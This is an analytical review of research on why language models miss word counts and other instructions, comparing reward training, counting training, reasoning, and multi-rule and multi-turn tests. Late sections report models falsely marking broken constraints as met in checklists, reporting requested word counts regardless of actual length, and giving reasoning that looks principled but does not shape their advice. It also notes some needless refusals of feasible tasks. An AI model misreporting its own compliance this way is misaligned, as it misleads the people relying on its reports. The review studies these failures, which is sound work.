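If models can already track length but training hasn't rewarded them for doing so, rewarding correct length should work quickly and with little data. The improvement should carry over to lengths outside the training range, and training them to count should add little. If models can't measure their text, a reward can still correct a general tendency to write too much or too little. But individual answers should still come out too long or too short, with larger errors at longer targets, and training in counting should help a lot. In practice the two explanations are hard to tell apart,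 because a reward can also lead a model to develop a skill it lacked.

Rewards can change the length of a model's answers even when they don't explicitly score length. In *Where and What to Reward?* (2026), a model's answers to everyday requests averaged 668 tokens before reinforcement learning. The average fell to about 440 when an automatic answer checker gave the rewards, and rose to as many as 729 when a reward model did.

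### Training on word caps

In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions*, Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues (2024) built AlpacaEval-LI (802 requests) and MT-Bench-LI (240 requests) by adding length caps to existing requests. GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Opus and Mistral Large first answered each request without a cap, and the length of the shortest answer became the cap. The table gives the percentage of answers that exceeded the cap, both when the prompt stated it and when it didn't.

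| Model | AlpacaEval, cap not stated | AlpacaEval-LI | MT-Bench-LI |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 77.1 | 49.3 | 44.2 |
| GPT-4o | 77.8 | 39.0 | 39.2 |
| Claude 3 Opus | 57.8 | 37.0 | 37.9 |
| Mistral Large | 49.7 | 17.6 | 20.8 |
| Llama-3-70B-Instruct | 84.2 | 10.2 | 20.3 |
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | 88.6 | 7.0 | 20.0 |

Of these six models, all now old, Llama-3-8B-Instruct was the smallest and broke the fewest length caps, although it wrote the weakest answers. It cut its average AlpacaEval answer from 303 words to 145, while GPT-4 Turbo still averaged 187. Staying under a cap takes only a rough sense of length and a safe margin, so GPT-4 Turbo's failures are unlikely to reflect a limit on what language models can do.

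The researchers then trained models on caps, a method they call LIFT. They started with 3,200 pairs of answers that people had ranked, and dropped the pairs whose lengths differed by less than ten words. Each remaining pair produced two new ones. Suppose raters preferred a 200-word answer to a 120-word one. With a cap of 210 words, both answers comply and the 200-word answer stays the preferred one. With a cap drawn at random from between the two lengths, say 150, the 200-word answer breaks the limit and becomes the rejected one. If raters had preferred the shorter answer, it stays preferred under both caps. (The paper counts 1,083 reversed pairs, but this recipe should reverse 1,894, the number in which the preferred answer was longer.)

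They trained on the old and new pairs together using direct preference optimisation (DPO), which moves a model towards the preferred answer in each pair without a separate reward model. For comparison, they ran ordinary DPO on the original pairs, and a version called R-DPO that penalises length in general. These are the results for Llama-2-70B-Base on the AlpacaEval requests:

| Training | Average words, no cap stated | Average words, cap stated | Answers over the stated cap |
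|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary DPO | 211 | 216 | 65.8% |
| R-DPO, stronger penalty | 187 | 178 | 45.0% |
| LIFT | 220 | 151 | 7.1% |

After ordinary training, stating a cap had no visible effect on length. The general penalty shortened all answers by a similar amount, with or without a cap. Only the model trained with LIFT wrote less when instructed to.

The LIFT model also usually stayed within caps much shorter than most it had trained on. When the researchers cut every cap to a tenth of its original value, nearly all fell below 50 words, which was rare in the training data. The ordinary model exceeded almost every cap, but the LIFT model exceeded fewer than 10%.

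The training took only a few thousand examples and transferred well, as we would expect if models had lacked an incentive to follow length instructions. Yuan, Kulikov and colleagues also found few length instructions in the preference data that developers had released, so ordinary training gave models little reason to attend to them. But the experiment covers only maximum lengths, which a model can meet by writing much less than the limit.

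### LARFT: a reward for exact lengths

Exact lengths don't allow that way out. In *LARFT*, Zhang and colleagues trained four open models, with three to eight billion parameters, on 8,732 English and Chinese requests for exactly 10 to 4,000 words. A program scored each finished answer:

reward = 1 − |length written − length requested| ÷ length requested, with a minimum of 0.

If the request is for 300 words, a 330-word answer scores 0.9 and a 450-word answer scores 0.5. The model has no running word count while it writes.

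The training method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), has the model write four answers to each request and compares each answer's reward with the average of the four. If the answers have 330, 360, 390 and 450 words, the average reward is 0.725, so training makes the 330- and 360-word answers more likely and the other two less likely. A bad answer can therefore become more likely if the rest of its group is worse, which is one reason the researchers added a counting task.

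In the counting task, the model receives each of its own answers again and has to count the words. A program supplies the correct number, and training raises the probability that the model gives it. Even an answer that missed its target length by a wide margin therefore provides a correct example for learning to count.

Training minimises both losses (measures of error) together:

total loss = GRPO loss + λ × counting loss,

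λ = 0.005 × (1 + cos(π*t* ÷ *T*)),

where *t* is the current training step and *T* the total number of steps. The weight λ falls from 0.01 to 0, so counting matters most at the start.

The table shows the average difference between the requested and actual length. The difference is given as a percentage of the target for LIFEBench requests for under 4,000 words, and in words for a test of short texts.

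| Model | LIFEBench, untrained | Reward alone | LARFT | Short texts, untrained | Reward alone | LARFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B | 38.8% | 30.7% | 20.0% | 28.8 | 13.9 | 7.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 31.0% | 17.2% | 10.8% | 24.0 | 9.0 | 7.0 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 44.7% | 22.3% | 18.0% | 11.8 | 5.5 | 5.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 41.1% | 19.7% | 12.7% | 12.7 | 6.6 | 7.0 |

Across three tests, Zhang and colleagues report an average gain of 20.92 points over the untrained models and 4.59 over the strongest competing method, which uses the length reward without the counting task. The reward alone therefore gained 16.33 points, or 78% of the total. This percentage is only a rough guide because the average combines two scores out of 100 with a reduction in words. The reward alone accounted for 65% of the gain on LIFEBench and 90% on Bai and colleagues' test of longer texts.

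Most of the improvement did not require teaching the models to count, which supports the incentive view. But with reward alone, the models still missed LIFEBench targets by 17% to 31% on average, or 50 to 90 words on a 300-word request.

The researchers also trained models on the counting task alone. The models' LIFEBench scores barely changed, from 46.0 to 46.8 for Qwen2.5-3B and from 40.9 to 40.7 for Llama-3.2-3B. Counting training helped only when training with a length reward followed it, and the models then scored 3.93 points higher than with the reward alone. This suggests that a model can learn about length without applying it. But the paper doesn't report how accurately the models counted after the counting training, so they may also have learned little from it.

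The extra gain from combining reward with counting may not come from counting at all. With reward alone, the model's answers soon lost variety and its progress levelled off, while LARFT kept its answers more varied and continued to improve. Holding the counting weight constant instead of lowering it reduced Qwen2.5-7B's LIFEBench score from 80.6 to 73.4, only 2.5 points above reward alone. An unrelated second task might have kept the answers varied just as well, but none was tested.

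### What the LARFT probes measure

To see whether the training had changed how the model represented length internally, the researchers trained probes to predict an answer's length from Qwen2.5-7B's activations at the answer's first and last tokens. LARFT gave the highest correlations at both. Predictions at the first token became accurate only from about the tenth of the 28 layers, while those at the last token were already accurate in the second. The researchers conclude that the model had learned both to plan length and to keep track of it.

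A simpler explanation for the first-token result is that the probe picked up the requested length, which was in the prompt. As a model gets better at hitting its target, the actual length gets closer to the requested one, so such a probe would look more accurate. This objection is weaker for the last-token result, but it still applies because the request is still in the input. The test was also small, with only 100 prompts. A better test would use answers that missed their targets, so that the requested and actual lengths differ.

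### When training on length makes other things worse

Zhang and colleagues also tried supervised fine-tuning on the same requests, with example answers of the stated length. All four models got worse. Qwen2.5-7B's average miss on LIFEBench rose from 31% to 60%. The researchers suggest that the long examples dominated the training, and that a model trained only to imitate correct examples never learns which lengths to avoid.

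Training a model to meet length instructions may make it worse at following the rest of a request. On IFEval, which tests verifiable constraints such as avoiding commas, Llama-3.1-8B's score fell from 85.9 to 73.4 after training on the length reward alone. It fell less with LARFT, to 81.4. Lamparth and colleagues saw a similar trade-off when a length penalty made answers shorter but more overconfident.

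### Time to draft and count

Developers can give a model time to draft an answer, count the words and revise, without retraining it. This extra reasoning can make up for a poor internal measure of length if the model uses the time to count. Among 2026 models, reasoning brought GPT-5.4 and two Claude models closer to exact token targets but didn't keep Gemini 3.8 Flash under a 3,000-word cap.

Senthil Kumar (2026), in *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts*, ran each of five Qwen3 models on the same IFEval prompts with reasoning switched on and off. Reasoning lowered the share of prompts on which a model met every constraint by only 0.6 to 3.5 points, but 10% to 20% of prompts went from pass to fail or the reverse.

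Reasoning raised compliance by 5.3 points on a group of five constraints that involve the whole answer, including its number of words. It lowered compliance by 8.5 points on nine constraints that a single slip can break, such as writing only in lowercase or ending with an exact phrase. Much of this loss came from changes in answer length, since it shrank to about two points when Senthil Kumar compared only answers of similar length. The groups were based on the Qwen3 results themselves, so the difference between them may be overstated, but four of Tencent's Hunyuan models showed the same pattern. Reasoning raised their compliance in the first group by 11 to 20 points. These gains are averages over all five constraints and don't show how much compliance with word counts improved.

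Discussing a length limit in the reasoning, like agreeing to it, appears to be a poor guide to whether the answer will comply. Senthil Kumar used a model trained for web search to score how closely the reasoning related to each constraint. For the group of constraints that includes word counts, the correlation between this score and compliance was about 0.02. The average score was highest in the 39 cases where the tested model broke a constraint that it had met without reasoning.

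A patching experiment suggests why reasoning helps with counting. Senthil Kumar took cases that passed with reasoning on and failed with it off, or the reverse, and copied activations from the passing run into the failing one, but only for the prompt tokens. For easily broken constraints, 52% of failures were repaired by at least one such copy, compared with 31% in the group that includes word counts. The benefit for that second group therefore seems to depend more on what the model works out while writing its reasoning. The two groups aren't directly comparable, because the easily broken constraints failed with reasoning on and the others failed with it off.

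Earlier work describes how reasoning can make models worse at following instructions. *When Thinking Fails*, which tested 15 models, reports that reasoning can focus a model on the content and make it neglect simple constraints, or lead it to add seemingly helpful material that breaks them. For example, an unrequested introduction could push a 300-word answer over its limit. In *Scaling Reasoning, Losing Control*, Fu, Gu and colleagues (2025) made models reason for longer by inserting "Wait" whenever they were about to stop. Longer reasoning reduced compliance, possibly because it put more text between the request and the answer.

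### Counting with code

A model that can run programs doesn't have to count words itself. It can draft the text, run a word counter on it, revise it and check again. *Hansel* (Song, Lee and Ko, 2025) shows GPT-3.5 counting ten words in a seven-word sentence, then getting the count right once it numbered the words. GPT-4 produced a similar conversation when told not to run Python code.

A program's exact word count helps only if the model runs the program on the final text and then leaves that text unchanged. A model with a code tool would also be a good test of whether incentives cause the failure. If it knows how to count words with the tool and still presents a 450-word text as 300 words, an inability to count doesn't explain the failure.

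### Length settings from OpenAI and Anthropic

Developers who build on these models can also use settings outside the prompt. OpenAI's help page on response length describes a "verbosity" setting for GPT-5 models with three levels, which "influences detail level but not hard limits". A separate setting caps the number of output tokens. There is no setting for a minimum, so OpenAI tells developers to state any minimum or exact length in the prompt, for example "Write a 50-word summary."

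One example on the page sets a target of about 80 words and caps the output at 120 tokens, or roughly 90 words. An answer that exceeded the target by more than about ten words would be cut off. Another suggested prompt sets a maximum of 100 tokens, with the instruction to say "Need more room" if that isn't enough. This gives the model an alternative to agreeing and then overrunning, though it still has to detect that its answer won't fit.

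OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4* describes verbosity more strongly, as determining how many tokens the model generates. But in a forum thread, *Verbosity Low not working with Reasoning None + GPT 5.1 API*, one developer reported that the low setting had no effect when reasoning was off. Someone replied with what they said was the line of text that passes the setting to the model, a "desired oververbosity" on a scale from 1 to 10. OpenAI hasn't confirmed this in the thread. If the reply is right, the setting is itself a vague written instruction, and a model can miss it for the same reasons as any other. OpenAI's guide to GPT-5.2 (2025) recommends concrete limits and gives an example in sentences and bullet points, which are easier to keep track of than words.

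Anthropic's "effort" setting affects every token a Claude model produces, including its reasoning, tool use and answer, so a developer who lowers it to get shorter answers may also get less checking. To control length itself, Anthropic's *Reducing latency* recommends asking Claude to be concise and using a token cap as the hard limit. Its example asks Claude Haiku 5.5 for two sentences under a cap of 1,024 tokens, which leaves room for reasoning but is far too high to limit the answer to two sentences.

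The same token cap also allows different amounts of text on different models. According to Anthropic, the same text takes roughly 30% more tokens on Claude Fable 5.1 than on models older than Claude Opus 4.7. A cap that allowed 300 words on those older models would allow about 230 on Claude Fable 5.1.

None of these settings accepts a word count. A developer who needs 300 words has to ask for them in the prompt, count the words in the result, and send the text back if the count is wrong.

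### Separating skill from incentive

When a length reward works, the model may have learned to use a measure of length it already had, or it may have learned to measure length. Comparing the same training with and without an accurate count gives better evidence of which happened.

Song and colleagues come close to testing this. They fine-tuned Phi-2, a small Microsoft model, on four sets of short summaries and dialogue replies. In one version, Gretel, each request stated the true length of the example answer. Another version, Hansel, added markers to the answers that tracked how many words remained. The table gives the average number of words by which the outputs missed the requested length.

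| Training data | Usual lengths, Gretel | Usual lengths, Hansel | 130 words, Gretel | 130 words, Hansel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyday dialogue (DailyDialog) | 0.2 | 0.1 | 18.5 | 2.1 |
| Booking dialogue (MultiWOZ) | 0.1 | 0.05 | 23.9 | 7.5 |
| One-line news summaries (XSum) | 0.5 | 0.3 | 10.4 | 1.0 |
| Longer news summaries (CNN/DM) | 1.6 | 0.4 | 7.4 | 1.0 |

At the lengths that were common in training, Gretel was almost exact without any counter. Training on stated lengths was essential, since a version of Phi-2 fine-tuned without them missed its targets on the longer news summaries by about 15 words, whether or not the prompt stated the target. So a small model can learn to write a summary of a few dozen words to within a word or two, which would be unlikely if it had a basic inability to measure text. Imitation may have worked here but not in the LARFT experiments because each Phi-2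 model learned one task with a narrow range of lengths.

At 130 words, Gretel missed by 7 to 24 words and Hansel by 1 to 7. Both had trained on the same texts, so a shortage of long examples can't explain the difference. Either training taught Gretel a skill that worked only at familiar lengths, or it taught Gretel to use an existing measure that gets less precise with distance, as the countdown in Llama-3.1-70B appears to. In both cases, Gretel had learned to aim for the requested length but couldn't count accurately at 130 words.

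A full test would compare four versions of one model: one with neither length training nor a counter, one given an accurate counter, one trained with a length reward, and one with both. If only the incentive is missing, the reward alone should work nearly as well as both together. If the skill is missing, adding the counter should substantially improve even the rewarded model, especially at longer targets. The test should include ordinary requests for several hundred words, since the Phi-2 results cover only short texts.

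Even then, a good result from the reward alone wouldn't show whether the model had the skill before training. To find out, researchers could leave the network unchanged and train only a small add-on that reads its activations and decides when to produce the stop token. The add-on should see the activations for only one token at a time, so that it can't keep count itself. If it stopped close to 300 words, the unchanged network must already have held a usable measure of length.

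## Whether saying and doing come apart under other instructions

Length may be a special case because a model has to keep count through the whole answer to write exactly 300 words, and most instructions don't require that. If models fail only because they count poorly, they should follow a ban on a word far better than a word count. If they fail because training rewards agreement without checking whether the answer complies, they should also agree to instructions that need no counting and then break them.

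Most tests of other instructions record only whether the answer met the instruction, not whether the model agreed to it first. They can show which instructions are hard, but few show a model agreeing to an instruction and then failing to follow it.

### Bullet points, keywords and word totals

*Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once* (Mariya Vasileva, August 2026) compares rules that need counting with rules that don't. Vasileva gave 15 models short writing tasks with 1 to 12 rules each, drawn from 36 types. One task asks for a three-paragraph essay on renewable energy that avoids the letter "e", has no word longer than eight characters, and includes "solar", "carbon" and "wind". Programs checked every rule. For some of the rules, the table gives the percentage of answers that followed them, averaged over the models.

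| Rule | As the only rule | Across requests with 1 to 12 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Use no digits | 99 | 83 |
| Avoid a given word | 98 | 90 |
| Include given words | 98 | 80 |
| Write an exact number of bullet points | 99 | 67 |
| Give every sentence a minimum number of words | 98 | 53 |
| Make the total number of words divisible by a given number | 24 | 22 |
| State the text's own word count correctly | 22 | 13 |

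Models can evidently count a few items when each has a visible marker, such as a bullet point, but counting words is much harder for them. Even the 24% success rate for divisibility may involve little skill, because a text of random length has a word count divisible by four a quarter of the time.

The last rule required the sentence "This text contains exactly N words", with the correct word count in place of N. The answer could be any length, but the model still got the count wrong in 78% of answers. This is the closest the study comes to measuring acknowledgement. But the rule required models to make the claim, so the result doesn't show how often they would make a false one unprompted.

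*Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench to test models on checkable rules they had not been trained on. It has 300 requests and 58 types of rule, many of which involve counting. In one sample from EvalScope's guide to running the test, *IFBench*, the response must include "kaleidoscope" once, "nebula" twice, "whisper" three times, "labyrinth" five times and "paradox" seven times.

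In July 2025, leading models such as GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored below 50% on IFBench, although many models scored above 80% on the older IFEval. Pyatkin and colleagues concluded that most models had overfitted to IFEval's 25 types of rule. Scores on IFBench have since risen sharply. Grok 4.3 leads Artificial Analysis' independent leaderboard, *IFBench Benchmark*, with 83.3%, ahead of Grok 4.20 and MiniMax-M3, both at 82.9%. But IFBench's rules have been public since 2025, so developers may have trained models on similar ones.

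IFBench measures only compliance, but comparing its two scores could provide some evidence about acknowledgement. The strict score is based on the whole answer, while the loose score also counts answers that pass once the first or last line is removed. An opening such as "Here is your recipe" is usually in the first line, so the difference between the scores is a rough upper limit on how often such a line alone broke a rule.

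Pyatkin and colleagues also trained Tülu 3, an open model with eight billion parameters, by rewarding answers that passed the checking programs. Its compliance with IFEval's length rules rose from 68.6% to 89.3%, and its IFBench score rose from 25.5% to 44.6%. Leaving length rules or keyword rules out of the training lowered the IFEval score most, while leaving out rules on capital letters or format barely changed it. Models can apparently learn formatting from training on other rules, but they need training on length rules to learn to follow those.

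The training had a drawback similar to that of training on length alone. Tülu 3's AlpacaEval score fell from 33.5 to 21.3, and models trained this way tended to prioritize the rule over the task. Asked for a tiramisu recipe in which no word appears twice, such a model would follow the rule even if that made the recipe worse.

### Banned words and letters

A model can obey a ban on a word without keeping a running count, because it only has to avoid the word each time it might come next. In *Don't Say It!*, Candussio, Padovani and colleagues (2026) tested such bans with Taboo, a party game in which a player describes a word without using the forbidden words listed on its card. They used 194 Italian cards and two small open models, Gemma 3 4B and gpt-oss-20b. The ban also covered words with the same root.

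When the prompt didn't mention the forbidden words, only 34.0% of Gemma's descriptions and 24.7% of gpt-oss-20b's with reasoning off happened to avoid them. When the prompt listed the words, these figures rose to 91.2% and 72.2%. With reasoning on, gpt-oss-20b reached 97.4%, and its few violations all used related forms of the forbidden words, not the words themselves.

In the baseline, the models tended strongly towards the forbidden words, so the ban overcame a habit, even in a model with four billion parameters. Reasoning helped, although Senthil Kumar found that it made Qwen3 models worse at rules that a single mistake can break. The Taboo descriptions could have at most 30 words, which left few chances to use a forbidden word. The study measured violations rather than acknowledgement, and its compliance scores cover the forbidden words but not the 30-word limit.

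Software can also enforce a ban directly. When the researchers set the probability of forbidden words to zero as Gemma wrote, it complied 98.5% of the time, and nearly all the remaining failures gave away the answer itself. Exact length has no equally simple fix, because software can block the stop token or cut the text off but can't make an essay reach a natural end at the 300th word.

Banned letters are much harder than banned words. Vasileva's models avoided a given letter only 47% of the time when that was the only rule. Tokens don't spell out their letters, so a model may fail to detect the "k" inside a word it is about to write. Adding other rules made little difference, and with eight or more rules the rate was still 45%. Vasileva sorted the 5,267 failures by what had broken the ban:

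| Where the letter appeared | Failures | Share |
|---|---|---|
| In the text the user had asked for | 4,022 | 76% |
| In the explanation for a refusal | 989 | 19% |
| In a restatement of the rule | 210 | 4% |
| Only through a confusion of capital and small letters | 46 | 1% |

A model that opens with "Constraint L1 requires no letter 'k'" breaks the rule by acknowledging it. Three Claude models produced 130 of the 210 cases like this. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Kimi K2.6 produced another 76, but they often failed to mark where their answers began, so some of these may come from working that wasn't meant to be part of the answer. The total is also uncertain because the paper's table lists 210 cases, but its description of the sorting method gives 114.

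GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 Pro mostly declined the task, and 840 of their 924 failures were refusals. Refusing scores the same as agreeing and then failing. Vasileva had screened out rule combinations with known contradictions, so many of these refusals were probably unnecessary, like o1-mini's refusal to write 8,192 words in one response.

In all 1,832 of their failures, the three Llama models and Grok 4.1 used the banned letter without restating the rule or refusing. Most broken letter bans, like most of the misses in the WISE test, therefore came without any visible acknowledgement.

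### Many rules at once

A request for 300 words usually comes with other instructions, and a model can fail to follow any of them. If it follows each instruction 95% of the time and its failures are independent, it will follow a set of eight instructions in full 66% of the time (0.95⁸). At 80% per instruction, it will do so 17% of the time.

Vasileva's models also followed each individual rule less often as the number of rules grew. With *k* rules in the request, the average rate for one rule was close to

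72.0% × 0.922^(*k* − 1).

With eight rules, this comes to 41%, and the models followed all eight in only 5.7% of answers. GPT-5.5 did best, following every rule in at least half of its answers when given up to six rules. Twelve of the 15 models fell below that level with three rules or fewer.

Failing one rule barely predicted failing another in the same answer. The average correlation was 0.067, and the main exceptions were rules that depend on the same feature. For instance, an answer with the wrong number of sentences breaks every rule that refers to that number. Models followed 41% of individual rules on average, but the rate varied widely across rules and models. If every model had a 41% chance of following each rule, fewer than one answer in a thousand would follow all eight. The actual rate is much higher, probably because strong models account for most of the successes. GPT-5.5 still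 followed 80% of individual rules when given eight.

Asking models to plan before writing did not help. Most of the models tested could handle one or two more rules when given either a chance to revise or five attempts at the same request. The five attempts helped only about two-fifths as much as independent attempts would have, because a model that failed a request once tended to fail it again. The test's output limit caused some failures. When Vasileva raised it from 4,096 to 16,384 tokens, Claude Opus 4.7 moved from tenth place to second.

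Other recent tests also combine rules. *LIFT* (2026), a paper unrelated to the length-training method of the same name, reports that IFEval has at most three rules per request, while *ComplexConstraints* has 10 to 40. *ComplexIF* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) spreads rules from IFBench over conversations with 4 to 10 user turns. Across 14 models, the average success rate was 33.4% with one rule, 20.5% with two and 12.5% with three. Gemini 3.1 Pro did best, with 48.4% over all tasks. Every task was possible, since GPT-5.4 or Claude Opus 4.6 had solved each one at least once in eight attempts.

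Reasoning raised Qwen3.5-27B's success rate from 22.3% to 37.6%, a larger gain than the researchers got from using a bigger model. They suggest that reasoning lets a model plan around the rules and check them before it answers. Vasileva's negative result for planning makes checking the more likely benefit, although the two studies tested different models.

Xu and colleagues also tested instructions about tone, audience and scope, which other models graded. The same 14 models followed 90.6% of these instructions, compared with 37.5% of the checkable rules. Two judging models could grade the same answer's tone differently, but a gap this wide suggests that the tested models struggle with precise control over form rather than with following instructions in general. Like Vasileva's study, *ComplexIF* measured compliance but not acknowledgement.

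### Rules that fade, and bans on style

Users often state a rule once and expect it to hold for the rest of a conversation. *ComplexIF* found that models followed rules from the first turn as often as rules from the last, but *SEQUOR* (Canaverde, Alves and colleagues, 2026) found that models clearly followed rules less often over 50 turns. *SEQUOR* took its rules from real chats, including numerical limits, formatting rules and style rules such as "All responses must be snarky" and "Don't use any pronouns". A judging model checked every answer from 11 models.

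When the user gave one rule at the start, average compliance fell by 26% between the first turn and the last. It fell by 38% with three rules at the start and by 63% when the user added the three rules one at a time. For Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, the best model, compliance fell by 25% and 40% in the two settings with three rules.

Some of this decline may have occurred because the software dropped the oldest turns, which could include the rule, when a conversation outgrew the model's input capacity. But compliance also fell by 27% in a setting where every active rule was at most 15 turns old. The models could still follow a new rule late in a long conversation. When the user replaced a rule with a new one, compliance returned to about its starting level, then declined faster than before.

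Conversation length probably doesn't fully explain the contrast with *ComplexIF*, since compliance with replaced rules in *SEQUOR* declined within ten turns. In *ComplexIF*, each model wrote only the final answer to a conversation that a stronger model had already generated. In *SEQUOR*, each model continued from its own earlier answers, so one lapse could serve as an example for the next answer. Neither study tested whether this difference explains the contrast.

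A ban on em dashes is a style rule of this kind, but none of these studies tests it separately. It is similar to Vasileva's ban on digits, which models followed 99% of the time when it was the only rule. A punctuation mark should be easier to avoid than a letter inside a word. But models that use em dashes heavily by default would have many more chances to break the rule, and *SEQUOR* suggests that they would break it more often as the conversation went on.

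*SEQUOR* measured only failure, so it doesn't show whether a model that had stopped following a rule could still state it.

### Restating a rule while breaking it

Kruthof (2026), in *Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation*, measured both whether models could restate their constraints and whether they followed them. Seven models wrote research proposals from briefs with five to eight firm constraints and a list of banned moves. Over six turns, the user pressed for improvements with requests such as "Make it more novel" and "Add one more component". After each of the first five turns, Kruthof copied the conversation and asked the model in the copy to restate the constraints, so that the restatement couldn't affect the proposal.

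The final restatements of the constraints were 97.3% accurate on average. The brief was still in the input, so the models only had to repeat the constraints, not remember them, just as a model can repeat "300 words" from a request. The conversations also filled at most 6.3% of a model's input capacity, so forgetting is an unlikely cause of the failures.

Many proposals still departed from constraints that the model had restated correctly. With Claude Opus 4.6 as the judge, the share that did so ranged from 7.9% for GPT-5.4 to 93.4% for Llama-3.3-70B. With GPT-5.4 as the judge, the range was 42.1% to 98.7%. These rates depend heavily on how strictly the judge defines a departure, and Claude Opus 4.6 rated 91% of the departures as stretching a constraint rather than breaking it. Human raters found a violation in 7.7% of proposals written in a single turn and in 36.6% of those written under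 pressure.

The prompts also asked for a checklist of constraints with the final proposal. Across five commercial models, Kruthof found 282 cases where the proposal broke a constraint. The models listed that constraint in 229 of these cases, marked it as met in 223 and flagged it as broken in none. They didn't flag any of the satisfied constraints either, so the checklist looked the same whether or not the model had complied.

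We would expect this result if agreement is a trained way of speaking, and most of the instructions tested had nothing to do with length. But the prompt asked for the checklist, so the models did not make these claims unprompted. They may also have counted a constraint as met when they had followed it only loosely, as a lenient human might.

In another part of the experiment, Kruthof tested whether acknowledgement helps by pausing some conversations after the second and fourth turns to have the model go over the brief again. With these pauses, Qwen3-235B's rate of departures from the brief was 36.0%, compared with 55.4% without them. Claude Sonnet 4.6's rate was 86.8% instead of 98.7%, but the pauses made hardly any difference for Llama-3.3-70B or two Gemini models. Restating a limit can therefore help some models, though users can't assume that it will.

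Proposals also violated resource limits, such as a budget, more often than prohibitions (19.8% versus 2.5%). The user kept asking for more, which makes a budget harder to keep but doesn't necessarily conflict with a prohibition.

### Stated values and later advice

A model can also state a value without acting on it. Rakshit, Zhang and Shen tested this in *Pseudo-Deliberation in Language Models* (May 2026), using 4,941 situations in which someone asks for advice. For each situation, the model rated ten values from Shalom Schwartz's psychological theory, including security, achievement and benevolence, as something its advice should encourage, discourage or treat neutrally. In separate runs, the same model gave the advice, either directly or after four steps of written reasoning. OpenAI models then labelled the values in the advice.

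The researchers measured the match with a macro-F1 score, which gives equal weight to the three labels and equals 1 for a perfect match. These are the scores on 500 of the situations:

| Model | Direct advice | Advice after reasoning | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.453 | 0.415 | 0.303 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.477 | 0.498 | 0.307 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 0.477 | 0.432 | 0.284 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.442 | 0.399 | 0.302 |

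The advice matched the stated values better than chance, but not closely, and reasoning made the match worse in three of the four models. Rakshit and colleagues call this pseudo-deliberation, meaning reasoning that looks principled but doesn't make the advice match the values. GPT-4o often mentioned values such as achievement and power in its reasoning, then left them out of its advice.

The score treats a value that the advice doesn't mention as neutral, so a model that rates achievement as worth encouraging and then gives advice on other grounds loses points without contradicting itself. The automatic labels also agreed only moderately with human ones. On average, GPT-4o's direct advice differed from its ratings by about a third of a step per value, where one step is the distance from "encourage" to "neutral".

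Rakshit and colleagues report that earlier research on this value–action gap mostly used multiple-choice questions and also found that models' stated values diverged from the actions they recommended. The models Blandfort and Pawar tested were similarly poor at predicting what they would do. Unlike most tests of checkable rules, these studies measure both what a model says and what it does, but what it says is a preference or a forecast, not an agreement to follow an instruction. Rakshit and colleagues also collected the ratings and the advice in separate runs, so the model's input contained no earlier commitment for it to keep.

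### Which failures share a cause with length

Missing a word count most clearly resembles failing other rules that require an exact total over a whole text. Models do badly on these rules even when no other rule competes with them, and rewarding answers that pass an automatic check improves performance on both these rules and length instructions. Both kinds of rule depend on an accurate running measure and a reason to act on it. The wording effects in WISE also appeared with a keyword rule, so they are not specific to length.

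Letter bans probably fail for a different reason, which is that the model lacks ready access to spelling. In 71% of the failures in ordinary text, the banned letter first appeared in the opening fifth of the response, whereas length errors grow as a text gets longer. Models also follow instructions less reliably as a conversation goes on, but that is a separate problem, because they miss length instructions even when these are in the latest message. A user who asks at the start of a conversation for every answer to stay under 100 words would face both problems.

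The number of rules can explain why a model does worse when a realistic request specifies a tone, a format and a list of points to cover as well as a length, but not why it misses a length when that is the only demand. Resource limits in research proposals also resemble length caps in that pressure to add components makes it harder to stay within a budget, much as an instruction to be thorough makes it harder to stay under a 3,000-word cap. In both cases the model may be giving up some of one instruction to follow another, and neither counting practice nor a word counter would fix that.

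The gap between stated values and advice has the least in common with length, because it has no exact target and some of it may disappear under a different scoring rule. However, Rakshit and colleagues got better results by correcting the finished advice than by correcting the reasoning before it, just as a word count is most useful on the final text. Correcting the final text doesn't work for instructions about how to do a task, because, as Shin points out, they leave no trace in it.

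False claims of compliance seem to be more general than any of these failures. In Kruthof's study, models marked broken constraints as met in their checklists, much as GLM-4-9B-Chat reported the requested word count regardless of how much it had written. Poor counting can't explain the checklist errors, since many of the constraints required no counting. So models may miss a word count for reasons specific to length, but claim to have met it for reasons that apply to many kinds of instructions. The evidence for a shared cause of these false claims so far comes mainly from one study, in which the prompt asked models to report whether they had complied.
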